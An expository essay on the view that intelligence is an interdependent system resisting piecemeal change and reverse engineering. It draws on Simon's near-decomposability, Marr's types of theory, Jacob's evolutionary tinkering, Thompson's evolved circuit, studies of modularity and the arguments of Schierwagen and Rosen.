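# The view that intelligence is an interdependent system that resists local change and reverse engineering

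## What does it mean to say that intelligence resists local change?

The interdependence view holds that intelligence arises from many mutually dependent processes, and that people therefore cannot understand or improve it one part at a time. Neuroscientists, cognitive scientists, philosophers of biology and AI researchers have defended versions of it. They agree that the brain is a tangle, but differ on what the tangle consists of, how it arose and what it rules out. The view is mainly an argument against reverse engineering, which means finding out how a working system does what it does, well enough to rebuild the function. An engineer reverse-engineers a gearbox by taking it apart and studying the pieces. That method works much less well on a brain if its parts do what they do only when they are working together.

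The popular image for this is the Rube Goldberg machine, named after a cartoonist who drew absurd contraptions for simple jobs. Alicea (2011), in *The "Machinery" of Biocomplexity*, describes it as a machine that performs a simple task, like flipping a light switch, through as many intermediate steps as possible, each triggering the next. Alicea applies the idea to biological systems in general. The cognitive scientist Philip Lieberman (2013), in *Philip Lieberman's Unpredictable Species*, applies it to the brain, whose layout he credits to the "opportunistic, Rube Goldberg" logic of evolution. He argues that walking, talking and reading have no organs of their own in the brain, and that circuits joining the cortex to the basal ganglia, deep structures that textbooks associate with movement, also serve thought. The neuroscientist David Linden (2008), in *Brain Evolution and Human Cognition*,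 described the brain as a pile of ad hoc solutions, "almost Rube-Goldberg-esque" in its complexity. He was referring to the way the brain produces intelligence from slow, leaky and unreliable nerve cells by connecting enormous numbers of them.

The image is a little off, because the steps in a Goldberg cartoon run in a line, while brains are full of loops. One stuck lever stops the whole contraption, so it is fragile, but it is also very easy to understand. One of Alicea's hypothetical diagrams suggests how a line might develop a loop. An accident reverses two elements of a three-step chain, and two new elements then restore the flow. The repair leaves a feedback link from the end of the chain to its beginning, which may need further elements to keep it in check.

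### Four claims that travel together

The image combines four separate claims. The first is that the brain contains many different mechanisms, and the second is that these mechanisms depend on one another. The third is that a local change, which alters one component or rule and leaves the rest of the system as it was, usually does harm or does nothing. The fourth is that people cannot understand the whole. Evidence for one claim is mostly not evidence for the others, though anyone who accepts all four will tend to treat it that way.

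A mind can have many mechanisms without those mechanisms depending on one another. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, quoted in *The SP theory of intelligence* (2015), said that the power of intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". The psychologist Gary Marcus calls the mind a kluge, which he defines as "a clumsy or inelegant—yet surprisingly effective—solution to a problem", a passage cited in *The SP Theory of Intelligence as a Foundation* (2016). Neither remark implies that the parts are entangled. A Swiss army knife has a dozen tools with hardly any dependence among them, so the blade still cuts if the corkscrew is removed. Some evolutionary psychologists have pictured the mind in roughly this way, as a set of Lego-like modules that natural selection produced one by one for jobs such as hunting and forming clans. Such a mind would be highly diverse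 yet fairly easy to alter one part at a time. Scientific American's *Evolution Did Not Snap the Brain Together like LEGOS* reports the dispute over whether such a set of modules exists at all.

A single number can also summarise the effects of many different mechanisms. People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor of intelligence. Yarkoni (2018) argues in *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* that the factor needs no common cause. If many mechanisms each help performance on many tests, the scores will correlate even when the mechanisms are independent. So a researcher cannot infer from correlated abilities that the underlying mechanisms depend on one another.

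A system can also be interdependent without having diverse parts. An artificial neural network can consist of one kind of simple unit, repeated many thousands of times, and be trained by one short rule: adjust every connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, almost any output may depend on almost all of the connections. *Concept of E-machine* makes a similar argument about the brain. Human engineers spend extra resources to keep functions in separate blocks, because separate blocks are easier to test and debug. Evolution economises on those resources, so different functions end up strongly integrated, but they may still be built from a relatively small set of basic mechanisms. This argument rests on plausibility and not on measurement, but it is enough to show that someone can believe both that intelligence is highly interdependent and that a few principles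 underlie it.

The claim that single changes fail needs particular care because experiments seem to test it most directly. If a knife blade is already ground to its best angle, any regrinding makes it worse, even though the blade doesn't depend on the knife's other tools. The same is true of anything already at its best, whether or not its parts are interdependent. So when an experimenter damages one brain region and performance drops, the drop alone is weak evidence of interdependence. A change that has no effect is also ambiguous, because the part may be idle or something else may be compensating for it. *Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions*, an essay on the website Edge, favours the second explanation for brains in general, on the grounds that a brain has several overlapping and competing ways of dealing with the world.

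A system can be impossible for a person to understand simply because it is too large. Yarkoni suspects that even with a complete library of facts about the brain, each neuroscientist would still feel ignorant, because no one could absorb and combine them all. That would be true whether or not the facts were connected.

### How much dependence is too much?

Everything in a brain affects everything else to some degree, so the useful question is how much. The standard way to frame this comes from *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Simon describes a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions dividing each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature,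 but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost one temperature.

The temperatures in this story are state variables, quantities that change as a system runs and help determine what it does next. Simon also gives each pair of cubicles a rate at which heat flows between them per degree of temperature difference. The rate is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. These rates are parameters, quantities that a modeller holds fixed while a model runs. Whether a quantity counts as a state variable or a parameter depends on the time scale. For example, the strength of a connection between two nerve cells can be treated as a parameter over one second but not over a week of piano practice.

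A system like the building is near-decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. According to Simon, each part therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Once the cubicles in each room have reached the same temperature, for example, one thermometer per room is enough to track the building.

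A smaller system shows what happens as the walls get thinner. Take four state variables in two pairs, *a*₁ and *a*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂. Each follows the rule d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + inputs, so that left alone it decays to zero. Each receives 0.5 times the value of its partner, and *c* times the value of each variable in the other pair. Now apply a constant push of 1 to *a*₁ and let everything settle. Setting the rates of change to zero and adding up each pair gives

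*a*₁ + *a*₂ = 2 / (1 − 16*c*²) and *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 4*c* / (1 − 16*c*²),

while the difference between *a*₁ and *a*₂ is always 2/3. The table gives the settled values for two choices of *c*.

| Coupling between pairs (*c*) | Pushed variable *a*₁ | Its partner *a*₂ | Each of *b*₁, *b*₂ | *b* as a share of *a*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 3.11 | 2.44 | 2.22 | 71% |

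Suppose a researcher removes the first pair and studies it on its own. The isolated pair settles with *a*₁ at 1.33. This predicts the value in the weakly coupled system to within about half a per cent, but it is wrong by a factor of more than two for the strongly coupled one, even though the researcher has measured everything inside the pair perfectly and each link between the pairs is less than half as strong as the links within them. The error arises because the first pair raises the second, which raises the first again. At *c* = 0.25 the system no longer settles, and the values grow without limit.

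One unit of time after the push begins, each *b* in the strongly coupled system has moved only about 11% as far as *a*₁. Most of the spill-over arrives later, so a brief experiment can make a system look more modular than it is.

Strong coupling does not in itself make the push harmful. Every link in the example is positive, so the same push raises the sum of all four variables by 10 in the strongly coupled system and by only 2.2 in the other. If higher values were better, strong coupling would help anyone working on one part at a time. Dependence spreads effects through a system, but a defender of the interdependence view has to show separately whether those effects damage the system or improve it.

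### From heaps to webs

Near-decomposable systems fall in the middle of a scale. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt (2006) bases this scale on a 1970 essay by the theoretical biologist Richard Levins, who distinguished aggregate, composed and evolved systems.

In an aggregate system, the property of interest is just a statistic of the parts, as the weight of a bag of coins is the sum of the coins' weights. Wimsatt lists four conditions for this. Rearranging the parts, or exchanging them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged. Adding or removing parts changes only its amount. Dividing the system into groups and pooling them again makes no difference. No part boosts or inhibits another's contribution. Few properties meet all four conditions. In Wimsatt's example, the total amplification of idealised amplifiers connected in series comes close, because it is the product of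 the separate ratios and so does not depend on their order. But if some of the amplifiers are wired in parallel, their positions affect the total.

Engineers usually build composed systems. An electronic oscillator needs an inductor, a capacitor, a resistor and a voltage source in the right arrangement, and none of those parts does anything like oscillating alone. The arrangement matters, but the engineer can still learn everything about each part by testing it on its own. This is not true of Levins's evolved systems, whose subsystems "have evolved together and are not even obviously separable", so an investigator may not know what to count as a part. Chirimuuta (2024), a philosopher of neuroscience, recalls an early twentieth-century theory that the whole nervous system decomposes into simple reflexes. Researchers did find parts, but Chirimuuta judges that the theory they built from them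 was not a good one.

In *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, the computer scientist Andreas Schierwagen (2018) places systems on a single scale from aggregate through near-decomposable to integrated, where the state of almost any subsystem affects almost any other. He rejects the assumption that brains are near-decomposable. His scale merges Simon's question of how strongly parts interact with Levins's question of whether the parts have properties that can be established separately. Strong interaction alone does not make a system impossible to analyze. The four-variable system with *c* = 0.2 is heavily coupled by Simon's measure but ordinary by Levins's, since its equations are known and a student can solve them in a few lines.

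Experiments must determine whether the brain is nearly decomposable, since theory gives only a loose prior. Simon observed that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems, yet common in nature. He wrote that this might partly be a selection effect, because if some important complex systems lack this structure, they may largely escape our observation and understanding. The systems that scientists already understand are a poor sample for judging the rest.

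### Why improving one thing at a time can stall

When the parts of a design depend on each other, testing changes one at a time can miss improvements. Suppose a design scores 100. Change X or change Y alone lowers the score to 90, but both together raise it to 120. If the two effects added, the pair would score 80, so the interaction contributes 40 points. Someone who tries one change at a time and keeps only those that help will reject X and Y separately and conclude that the design cannot be improved.

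The improver can escape the trap by accepting a temporary loss or by testing changes in combination, though the number of tests grows quickly, since a thousand possible changes make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Or the improver may learn from some theory of the design that X and Y belong together, and then treat them as one change. The trap then disappears, even though the design is the same. Whether a change counts as local depends on how the system is divided into parts, so a system that resists local change under one division may be fairly easy to improve locally under a better one.

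Simon uses the example of a safe to show how much feedback on individual parts can shorten a search. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs, on average, fifty billion billion attempts. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one by one in about five hundred attempts. Piecemeal improvement works when feedback shows that each part is right. For the design that scores 100, the feedback is worse than none, because each correct change looks like a mistake when made alone.

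The arithmetic shows that such traps can exist, but not that they are common in brains or that most routes to a better design pass through one. A system with one trap and a thousand routes that avoid it would be easy to improve.

### Understanding what, exactly?

Whether people can understand a brain depends on what they want to know about it. The vision scientist David Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separated what a system computes and why from the procedure by which it does so, and remarked that the choice of procedure usually depends on the hardware. In his later book *Vision* these became three levels: what is computed, by what procedure, in what hardware. Marr's illustration is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its component frequencies. Mathematicians can state it completely without saying how anyone works it out. One procedure, the fast Fourier transform,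 runs through a series of steps and suits a digital computer; another exploits the behaviour of light in an optical device and does the work in parallel. A new and faster procedure need not add anything to the theory of what a Fourier transform is. (Marr also allowed for problems with no clean theory of this kind, which he called Type 2.)

A mechanism can have a clear, simple function even when its parts are too interdependent for anyone to fully understand how it works. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, gives two examples in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. The first is a group of about thirty neurons in the crustacean stomach nervous system that generates a regular oscillation. Neuroscientists have had the wiring diagram for years and still cannot fully explain how the circuit works, yet Byrnes says he could write the oscillation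 in one line of code. The second is an electronic circuit of 37 logic gates that an artificial evolutionary process designed in the 1990s. It did its job, but it behaved differently on nominally identical chips and did not use all its transistors as on/off switches. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) similarly argues that the lesson of biology for machine intelligence lies in the functions that organisms compute, and that the neural machinery is one solution among others.

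This answer works only where someone can say what function is being performed. That is easy for a stomach rhythm. Byrnes thinks it is feasible for the neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform system for prediction and action. He is much less sure about the brainstem and hypothalamus. An inborn reaction there might have been a net benefit to our ancestors because it helped them in 500 kinds of situation and hurt them in 499, and there would be no simple way to say what it is for.

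The distinction between a learning algorithm and learned content cuts across Marr's levels. A learning algorithm is the rule by which a system changes with experience, and learned content is what the system comes to contain as a result. In the human brain, Linden says, DNA holds only a rough map of the wiring, and experience settles the fine detail. Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, imagines a brain that scientists have understood well enough to rewrite as software. The learning algorithms would be readable code with sensible variable names, but the content, one person's memories, beliefs and desires, would be a giant table of numbers that nobody could read. He contrasts this with a copy that nobody understands at all, a block of data that behaves like a particular person but "mostly just breaks" if someone changes random bits.

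Whether intelligence resists local change has to be asked separately about the numbers in a trained system and about the rule that produced them, because a better rule can rebuild all the content that depends on it. The network with the one-page recipe could be very hard to change by editing its connections by hand and still improve when a single line of its training rule is changed.

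## Why would evolution build intelligence as a patchwork?

On the interdependence view, intelligence is a patchwork because natural selection modifies what already exists instead of starting over. It keeps whatever works well enough at the time, however awkward the arrangement. Nothing in the process keeps functions separate, so over millions of years parts take on additional jobs and come to depend on one another. A brain that evolved this way should therefore be hard to divide into independent parts.

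The geneticist François Jacob (1977), in *Evolution and Tinkering*, compared natural selection to a tinkerer rather than an engineer. An engineer works to a plan, with materials and tools made for the job, and a good one comes close to the best that current technology allows. A tinkerer has no plan and makes do with odds and ends, turning a broken chair into a radio cabinet. Lungs are one of Jacob's examples. Some freshwater fish in stagnant pools began swallowing air and absorbing oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. A larger surface absorbed more oxygen, so selection favoured fish with pouches there, and the pouches evolved into lungs.

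Jacob thought tinkering was clearest in molecules. A random string of amino acids has almost no chance of being a useful protein, so new proteins mostly come from old ones. A copying accident duplicates a gene, the spare copy can accumulate mutations, and occasionally the altered protein does something new. The change may also disturb the protein's interactions with other proteins, which can favour changes in them too. Jacob pointed to blood clotting, inflammation and the complement system, part of the body's immune defences. Each is a cascade of about ten proteins in which one protein cuts the next into active fragments, and a fragment from one cascade can become active in another.

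This shows that functions can become entangled, but not that they usually do. Reuse creates dependence when a part takes on a new job while keeping its old one, because any later change has to suit both. Duplicating a gene can have the opposite effect, because the original keeps the old job while the copy takes on the new one, and selection can then change each separately. Jacob gives no reason to expect functions to end up shared more often than separated.

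Later research has undermined his example from the brain. Following the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, he describes an intellectual neocortex sitting on top of an old emotional brain that it only partly controls, like a jet engine on a horse cart. Comparative anatomists have since found counterparts of the neocortex in other vertebrates, and the older structures have also kept evolving. Even if the description were accurate, it would show two badly coordinated parts that are easy to tell apart, rather than an interdependent system.

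### Marr's two types of theory

In the same year, Marr asked what kind of theory scientists could hope to have of an evolved system. He called a problem Type 1 if it has a clean theory of what is computed and why, as the Fourier transform does. Other problems can be solved only by many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Marr called this kind of account a Type 2 theory. Simon had used almost the same words in *The Architecture of Complexity* for a structure with no redundancy, whose shortest description is the structure itself. By contrast, he showed that a pattern of 64 letters made from repeating blocks takes only 35 symbols to describe.

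Marr's main candidate for a Type 2 theory was the problem of predicting how a protein will fold. Many influences act on a long chain of amino acids as it moves around in a liquid. Only a few of the possible interactions are decisive at any moment, and different ones matter at different stages. A simplified theory has to ignore some interactions, so it will fail if most interactions are crucial at some stage. Physicists can often avoid this problem because electrical and gravitational forces, for example, normally act independently. In folding, several kinds of interaction occur at once and are roughly equally important. Marr added that the two types of theory are the ends of a spectrum.

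Marr suspected that grammar might be another case. The linguist Noam Chomsky had tried to give English syntax exactly the kind of abstract theory that Marr called Type 1. But Marr thought language presumably exists to turn a many-dimensional mental structure into a one-dimensional string of words, which a listener can turn back into the structure. The rules of syntax may then be wired-in conventions for doing this tedious job, with no deep principle of intelligence behind them.

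Marr's precedent was the perception of texture. The vision scientist Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if they differ in certain simple statistics of brightness. The theory was simple and fitted much of the data, but Julesz himself found textures that differ in these statistics and still look the same. Marr preferred an account based on many messy grouping processes with seemingly arbitrary biases, such as toward vertical or horizontal arrangements.

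Marr did not mean to excuse messy theories, since failing to find a Type 1 theory does not prove that none exists. Most AI programs of his day were Type 2 theories by default, and he warned that a simple theory might have been "lost in the fog" of small programming decisions. Similarly, if the best current account of some ability of the brain is a long list of mechanisms, the ability may work that way, or researchers may not yet have found a simpler account.

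A Type 2 system can still be open to local change. Marr thought that separating a figure from its background might be a mixture of several subproblems with no single theory behind them, but he expected researchers to work out the techniques one by one, and the whole system to perform better as they added each. He supposed that evolution had added visual modules in much the same way. His only important constraint on the system was that it should be "roughly modular, so that new facilities can be added easily".

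Machine learning later succeeded at predicting protein structures. In 2020 DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the structures in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The network had learned from roughly 170,000 known structures. It also used the sequences of related proteins, which hint at a protein's structure because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together.

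Marr had thought the most promising studies of protein folding were brute-force simulations of the moving chain. AlphaFold 2 skips the movement and predicts the chain's final shape, so how a protein folds remains a partly separate question. Its success did not produce a Type 1 theory either, though one could conceivably be hidden in the network's many millions of parameters. But it does show that a learning system with enough examples can solve a Type 2 problem even if no one finds a short theory of it. Protein researchers had an unusually good supply of examples, with 170,000 known structures, and not every problem has that many.

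### Kludges and bags of tricks

Gary Marcus's kluge belongs to a longer tradition that describes the mind as a collection of makeshift solutions. *The Society of Mind* (1986), the source of Minsky's remark about our "vast diversity", also contains an argument about dependence. Minsky asks why fish, birds and people all keep their brains in their heads. He answers that once an early ancestor had gathered so many functions there, much of the rest of the anatomy came to depend on the arrangement. A mutation that moved any part of it would do harm in the short run, even if a different layout would have been better in the end. This dependence explains how an animal can become trapped like the design that scores 100.

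In the 1980s the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran called visual perception a "bag of tricks". On his account, the visual system relies on rules of thumb, such as the assumption that light comes from above, and never solves the general problem of reconstructing a scene. This is a claim that the tricks are varied, but Ramachandran also suggested that they are interdependent. He compared them to two drunks who cannot walk unaided but stagger along by leaning on each other.

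Francis Crick, who discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson and later turned to neuroscience, warned in his memoir *What Mad Pursuit* (1988) that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, is useful in physics but can be dangerous in biology, where later mechanisms modify earlier ones. His warning applies equally to a brain made of inelegant but separate modules and to one made of interdependent parts.

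Marcus himself comes closer to interdependence in *Kluge* (2008). He retells a story from the neurobiologist John Allman about a power station that could never shut down for a complete refit, so its engineers had laid computer controls over vacuum tubes, and vacuum tubes over pneumatic ones. An animal cannot shut down for a refit either. Marcus's main example is human memory, which works by cues and context rather than by address, as a computer's does. He blames it for a range of errors in belief and reasoning. If so many later abilities rest on an old kind of memory, changing that memory would disturb all of them. But this dependence runs mostly in one direction. In the power station, engineers could still replace the computers without changing the pneumatic tubes.

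### A circuit that nobody designed

Nobody can rerun the evolution of the brain, but in 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used mutation and selection to design an electronic circuit (Thompson 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using a 10 × 10 block of cells in the corner of a reconfigurable chip, with no clock to time the tones. Each cell responds within about five billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a tenth of a millisecond per cycle, and many people thought the task impossible.

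A string of 1,800 bits set the configuration of the cells. A computer started with fifty random strings, loaded each into the physical chip, scored how differently the chip responded to the two tones, and bred the next fifty from the better ones with a few mutations each. None of the original fifty could do the task. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and by about 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone. Thompson's earlier attempts had failed because the scoring registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements went unrewarded, as they would for Simon's burglar if the dials didn't click.

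To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held them at constant values one after another, and kept each one constant if the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the hundred were needed. (Byrnes gives the number as 37 logic gates.) Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of these constant severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. In one corner, holding certain cells constant had too little effect individually for the automatic test to detect, but holding all of them constant had a quite noticeable effect. An experimenter who disabled one cell at a time might have concluded that the whole corner was unnecessary.

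So a blind process can produce a system whose parts are hard to separate, for the reason given in the evolutionary argument. Selection on output alone does not require the separate blocks that human designers rely on. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) had already noted in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that this lack of constraint has drawbacks. One drawback in Thompson's circuit was sensitivity to temperature. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that it was exposed to while evolving, but began to make errors outside it.

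But evolution could still adapt the circuit. When Thompson loaded it into a different region of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance. Small random changes, selected by testing the whole circuit, had repaired something that nobody could fully explain. Thompson also points out that the lack of modularity was unsurprising, since nothing in his genetic encoding favoured modularity. Natural evolution may or may not have such a bias.

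### The watchmakers

Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* that evolution favors systems built from stable parts, and illustrated this with a parable about two watchmakers. Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the small unit he is working on.

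Suppose an interruption comes with probability *p* each time a watchmaker adds a part. On average, he must try to add a part ((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1) / *p* times to finish an assembly of *n* parts. Tempus needs one assembly of 1,000 parts, and Hora needs 111 assemblies of ten.

| Chance of interruption per part | Attempts per watch, Tempus | Attempts per watch, Hora | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
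| 0.005 | 29,900 | 1,141 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 million | 1,174 | about 2,000 |

Simon considered only the last case, and his rougher estimate put the ratio at about 4,000. The advantage of subassemblies is very large if interruptions are frequent and almost disappears if they are rare. Simon admitted his assumptions were unrealistic but believed they understated the benefit.

A bigger difficulty in applying the parable to brains is that a half-built watch is useless, whereas every ancestor of a living animal was itself a working animal. The parable therefore suits the origin of stable units, such as cells, better than the slow remodelling of an organ that has to work throughout. *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (Simon, 2002) later avoided this problem by claiming that, under mutation and natural selection, nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness much faster than others.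 For example, if a change to the liver doesn't affect the kidneys, selection can improve both at once.

Not everyone agrees. Speakers at ISHPSSB (2001), a conference on the history and philosophy of biology, described simulations in which selection on many genes linked even seemingly unrelated elements through interactions across the whole organism. The ability to adapt quickly is also beneficial only over many generations, so selection for it is indirect at best and may be too weak to explain how much modularity biologists find.

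### When modules do evolve

The forum essay *Evolution of Modularity* remarks that simulated evolution usually produces a mess, so researchers have looked for what natural evolution has that the simulations lack. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits and switched the goal every 20 generations, always to one built from the same subproblems. These circuits became modular, while circuits evolved with a fixed goal were highly non-modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) followed up with a version simple enough to solve mathematically. Some evidence from nature supports the idea, since bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic networks. But nobody knows how many environments change in this modular way, or whether they change fast enough to produce modularity.

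Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that modules can evolve without any change in the environment if selection favours less wiring. Their networks had to report whether both halves of a simulated eight-pixel retina contained a pattern of interest. Some runs selected only for accuracy, while others also selected for less wiring, though wiring counted only a quarter of the time. After 25,000 generations, the networks selected for less wiring had a median score of 0.42 on a standard index of modularity, against 0.18 for the others. The inputs from the left and right halves fell into separate modules in 56% of the runs that selected for less wiring, and in none of the other runs.

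The wiring cost also improved performance. The typical network that evolved with it solved the task perfectly, while the typical network that evolved without it reached 98%. When Clune and colleagues changed the question to whether *either* half contained a pattern, perfect networks that had evolved with a wiring cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for perfect networks that had evolved without one. They also found many perfect networks that were non-modular and had high wiring costs, which helps explain why selection for accuracy alone never made the networks modular. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar result for modules arranged in a hierarchy. Without a wiring cost, hierarchy failed to evolve even when the task itself was hierarchical.

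These results seem to conflict with the argument in *Concept of E-machine* that evolution merges functions to save resources. Both may be right, because an animal can save resources in two ways. It can save components by making one component do two jobs, and it can save wiring by keeping most connections short and local. Nervous systems clearly face pressure to save wiring. Several studies suggest that their total wiring is close to the minimum, either because they have few long connections or because their neurons are placed in positions that reduce wiring.

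The retina task, however, splits neatly into two halves, which favors modularity. When Clune and colleagues used a task that required combining information from all eight pixels, penalizing wiring still increased modularity, but the networks were less modular than on the divided task. How far the result applies to intelligence depends on how far the problems that brains solve can be split up, which cannot be determined from the simulations.

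### A tangle that kept improving

The evolutionary argument removes one reason to expect a brain to look engineered, but it doesn't establish how strongly the parts depend on one another. From the theory alone, we should probably expect a compromise, with dense clusters, sparser links between them, and a fair number of parts that do several jobs. That is compatible with almost any position on the interdependence view except the extremes.

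It also explains more about how a system arose than about what its function requires. Jacob observes that tinkerers who tackle the same problem tend to end up with different solutions. Octopuses and humans both have eyes with lenses that work in almost the same way, but the light-sensitive cells point towards the light in the octopus and away from it in the human. The human eye's awkward wiring comes from the materials that selection had available, so a camera maker doesn't need to copy it. Some of the brain's tangle may also be a result of its history that intelligence doesn't require.

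The history of brains also counts against the strongest claim about local change, which is that small changes almost never help. Selection produced human intelligence by repeatedly altering brains that already worked, and it could not have done so if helpful small changes were that rare. A defender can reply that evolution had an immense number of trials and needed only one route to succeed.

A better reply is that a small change to the genome need not be a local change to the brain. Jacob thought that mammals had diverged mainly through mutations in regulatory circuits, which alter when, where and in what quantity an embryo makes the same basic components. One such mutation could enlarge several brain regions together, along with the connections between them. An engineer who edits a finished brain one region at a time cannot do this with a single edit.

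## Does mutual dependence rule out analysis into parts?

Most researchers would use experiments to determine how strongly the parts of a brain depend on one another. A few theorists think the answer is already clear enough to rule out the usual method of explaining the brain part by part. They argue that this method cannot work for any system whose parts all affect one another, however good the experiments become.

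### Schierwagen's argument

Schierwagen gives the most explicit version of this argument. He criticizes projects such as the Blue Brain Project, which set out to reverse-engineer the mammalian brain through detailed simulation. He thinks such projects disappoint because of the assumptions behind their method, whereas their supporters usually blame wrong parameters, too small a model or too little computing power.

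On his account, reverse engineers start with a capacity, such as recognising a face, and split it into simpler capacities that the system exercises in a certain order. They also split the brain into physical components whose properties do not depend on their surroundings. Then they match each simpler capacity to one component. If all of this works, anyone who makes the components and connects them properly reproduces the original capacity.

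Schierwagen denies that brains meet these conditions. One function may be spread over many regions, and one region may serve several functions (the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa speaks of an "entangled brain"), so functions and regions do not match one to one. Schierwagen also puts the brain at the integrated end of his scale, where interactions are strong and nonlinear, meaning that the combined effect of two influences is not the sum of their separate effects. Cutting up such a system destroys the interactions that made it work. He concludes that both taking the brain apart and rebuilding it "must necessarily fail".

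He also argues that many different internal organisations can produce the same behaviour, so researchers cannot work back from behaviour or activity to the organisation behind it. This is a real problem if researchers only observe, but they can also stimulate or silence parts of a brain. Two circuits that look alike when left alone may respond differently to such a disturbance.

The larger weakness is Schierwagen's strict idea of a part. Hang two identical pendulums side by side and connect them with a spring. For small swings, their displacements *x*₁ and *x*₂ follow

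d²*x*₁/d*t*² = −*ax*₁ − *k*(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and d²*x*₂/d*t*² = −*ax*₂ − *k*(*x*₂ − *x*₁),

where *a* reflects gravity and *k* the stiffness of the spring. Neither pendulum's motion makes sense without the other's. But let *u* be the sum of the displacements and *v* their difference. Adding and subtracting the equations gives

d²*u*/d*t*² = −*au* and d²*v*/d*t*² = −(*a* + 2*k*)*v*.

The sum and the difference of the two pendulums' displacements oscillate independently, however stiff the spring is. The system therefore has two separate parts, each involving both pendulums. The analysis into these parts is exact, even though Schierwagen's matching condition fails completely.

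He could fairly reply that a brain, unlike these equations, is nonlinear. No general method of this kind exists for nonlinear systems. So the pendulums are a counterexample to the inference from "everything interacts" to "nothing can be analysed", but they don't settle whether systems with strong nonlinear interactions can be analysed.

Schierwagen also defines near-decomposability more strictly than Simon did, as the assumption that interactions between components have a negligible effect on capacities. Simon required only that the interactions be weak, and in his example of a building, the slow leakage of heat between rooms determines the final temperature. A brain whose parts interact weakly, but enough to affect its capacities, could therefore be nearly decomposable by Simon's definition but not by Schierwagen's.

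### Rosen's closed loops

Some of Schierwagen's opponents say that strongly nonlinear systems seem indivisible only because mathematicians lack the right techniques. He answers them by drawing on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who studied how a theory can fit its subject. Suppose a cup of coffee cools from 80°C to 60°C. A modeller measures the starting temperature, puts the number into an equation, calculates a later value and translates it back into a predicted thermometer reading. The model succeeds if the prediction matches the coffee's actual temperature. Rosen called this the modelling relation, and stressed that neither the coffee nor the equation determines what the modeller should measure.

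Rosen called a system simple if a computer can run every model of it, and complex if some of its models are not computable. Complex systems, he thought, contain loops of mutual definition that break when someone takes the system apart. His main example was the living organism, which he represented by an abstract scheme called an (M,R) system, for metabolism and repair. A set of enzymes, *f*, turns raw materials *A* into products *B*. Enzymes wear out, so a repair process Φ makes new *f* out of *B*. But Φ wears out as well, and giving every repairer its own repairer would go on forever. Rosen's solution was to let the products themselves replace Φ. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, write the scheme as

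*B* = *f*(*A*), *f* = Φ(*B*), Φ = *B*(*f*).

Only *A* comes from outside. Rosen called this property "closure to efficient causation", made it his definition of life, and claimed to prove that no machine could have it.

The proof has drawn heavy criticism. Chu and Ho (2006), in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*, reconstruct it using a version of the loop in which *f* has two jobs, making *B* and making Φ. Suppose the system is a machine, so a list of its states describes it completely. Then either *f* splits into two pieces with one job each, or some piece of it does both jobs. If *f* splits, each piece needs its own repairer, so Φ has to split too, and at least one piece of Φ is left with nothing to repair it. Rosen ruled out a piece doing both jobs because he believed that in a machine "functions are always localized into corresponding organs",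 and he concluded that a closed system could not be a machine.

Chu and Ho show that ordinary machines break Rosen's rule, because even in a computer, what a component does depends on the rest of the system. A machine can run in the left half of a grid of simple cells, like those in the Game of Life, while the right half stays blank. By Rosen's rule, some particular cell on the left must carry out a function. If the same machine runs in the right half instead and the left half is blank, that cell still exists and has a state, but it no longer carries out any function.

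This objection also weakens Schierwagen's argument, because his requirement that each function have its own component is essentially Rosen's rule about machines. Engineers understand computers, so if computers break the rule too, breaking it does not make brains impossible to analyze.

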